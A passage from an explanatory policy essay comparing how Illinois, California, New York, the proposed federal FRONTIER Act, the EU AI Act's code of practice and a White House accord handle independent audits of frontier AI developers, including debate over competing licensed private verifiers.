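Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes. It is the first such requirement in any state, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

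New York does not require an outside audit. Its RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's SB 53 in relying mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 relies on companies to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence because they know most about their own systems, while government bodies check what they disclose. This should produce useful information, but officials need the staff and skills to check it.

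The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including major updates, and sets different duties for two sizes of company. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the size thresholds, which are based on revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

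| | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | $5 billion | $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by licensed IVOs |

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). An annual audit would check whether they did. For very large developers, the IVOs would have the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. This second check matters more because a company could fully comply with a framework that is too weak.

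The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, the bill would override state laws that place new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50. That could end the compulsory audits in Illinois and block those California is considering. AB 1405 might survive because it regulates auditors rather than developers.

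OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of 9 September. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

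### The European Union

The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require these developers to use an outside evaluator, but its code of practice does. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act.

Under the code, a developer has independent external evaluators test a model in addition to its own tests, with two exceptions. It can skip the external tests if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip them if it searches early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

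The second exception is understandable in a field with a few dozen organisations. But a developer that offers two weeks, little access and a strict confidentiality contract might find no evaluator willing to accept, and could then use the exception. The Commission should ask to see the terms the developer offered.

Developers who sign the code keep their safety documentation for at least ten years after a model's release. They publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The Commission's AI Office gets a much fuller version, so it can notice when a summary leaves out something important.

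Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models without relying on the developer's evaluators. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Access for these evaluations can include the source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

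An evaluator who knows the Commission might repeat the work has good reason to be careful, as the auditors in Gujarat had when they expected back-checks. But the Act does not license evaluators of general-purpose models, so the Commission has no simple way to exclude a bad one.

The Act is stricter with the certifiers of certain high-risk systems, including some that identify people from their faces. These certifiers are notified bodies, as TÜV was for PIP. National authorities approve and monitor these bodies, which must normally carry liability insurance.

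### The White House accord

Under the White House accord, which is only "morally binding", each of the six signatories hires its own auditor and can choose one it expects to be lenient. A signatory could also sign a contract by the end of December and then wait years for the audit's result.

The accord and the various laws and proposals handle the auditor's independence, the record and publication very differently:

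| Rules | Status | Independence | Records and publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's AB 1405 | Law, with the ban on unregistered audits from 2029 | No conflicting interests, self-review or job talks during the audit | Evidence kept for ten years; report goes to the auditee |
| California's SB 813 | Law, but the status is voluntary | No control by the company; pay can't depend on the result | Yearly report to the state on methods and funding, not on findings |
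| California's November proposals | Recommendations | Licences the state can revoke; it might also assign the work | Regulators get unredacted findings |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Licensed IVOs assess the largest developers | Developers publish their safety frameworks |
| EU AI Act and code | Law and a voluntary code | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can appoint its own experts | Developers keep documentation for ten years; limited public summaries |
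| White House accord | Voluntary | The developer hires the auditor | No deadline for finishing the audit |

### Competing licensed verifiers

The IVOs in California's laws and the FRONTIER Act come from a broader idea. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets. In these markets, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators. Each AI developer has to buy the services of one. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the outcomes, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail.

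Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, promotes a similar, voluntary system that gives participating developers some protection from lawsuits. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the California bill. Fathom also welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that verifiers could "insulate the facts" about AI systems from political decisions about what to do with them.

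The best argument for private verifiers is that governments lack the people and money to do the work. The US government's own AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, this would pay for only a few audits at their third level. Private verifiers can charge developers the full cost and pay enough to attract people who understand the systems. They can also revise their tests in weeks, while a legislature may take years to revise a law.

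Scholl objects that verifiers would compete on speed and price. A developer gains little from a thorough check, so it would choose the verifier that did the minimum the government required. A strict verifier would lose clients, as happens in credit ratings. Scholl adds that customers may not correct this, because an AI system may harm strangers rather than the people who buy it. Those buyers may prefer a product with more features and fewer checks, whereas someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because a fire could hurt them.

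Withdrawing a licence may also be a weak threat. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. He also notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000. There are even fewer AI evaluators. If a state had licensed three verifiers and one did poor work, officials might hesitate to leave developers with only two.

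The two proposals also give verifiers different powers over developers. Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators impose real penalties. In Fathom's version, according to Scholl, a verifier's only serious sanction is to stop certifying the developer, which also ends the verifier's income from that developer.

Scholl doubts that facts can be insulated from politics at all, and gives the example of vaccines, which are safe but remain politically controversial. This is true, but it applies equally to government testing, so it isn't a strong reason to prefer one system over the other.

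To prevent a race to the bottom, California's November proposals, on which Hadfield advised, would have officials assign the evaluations, so a verifier would gain no business by being lenient. Regulators would also receive every unredacted finding and could notice a verifier that never found anything wrong. SB 813's ban on result-dependent pay helps only a little. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. METR feels this pressure even though it takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations.

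Under another proposal, California would add a surcharge to the fees that companies pay auditors and spend the money on public computing. This could undermine the other proposals, because a developer that chose a cheaper audit would save on both the fee and the surcharge. A flat charge on each developer could raise the same amount without discouraging thorough audits.

Verifiers could still compete if the state assigned their work, though Scholl fears they wouldn't. Instead of assigning work by lottery, the state could give verifiers systems with planted faults, repeat a random sample of their tests, and send more work to those that did well. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy. Gujarat's experience with paying for accuracy is some reason to think this would work.

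Scholl is probably right about a market in which developers choose their verifiers, which SB 813 allows today. The objection is much weaker if the state assigns verifiers and checks their work. So far California has only a recommendation to consider assigning them.

The state agency would also have to remain independent. The American AI testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that the government could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, the department that houses the centre will have the power to halt dangerous models.
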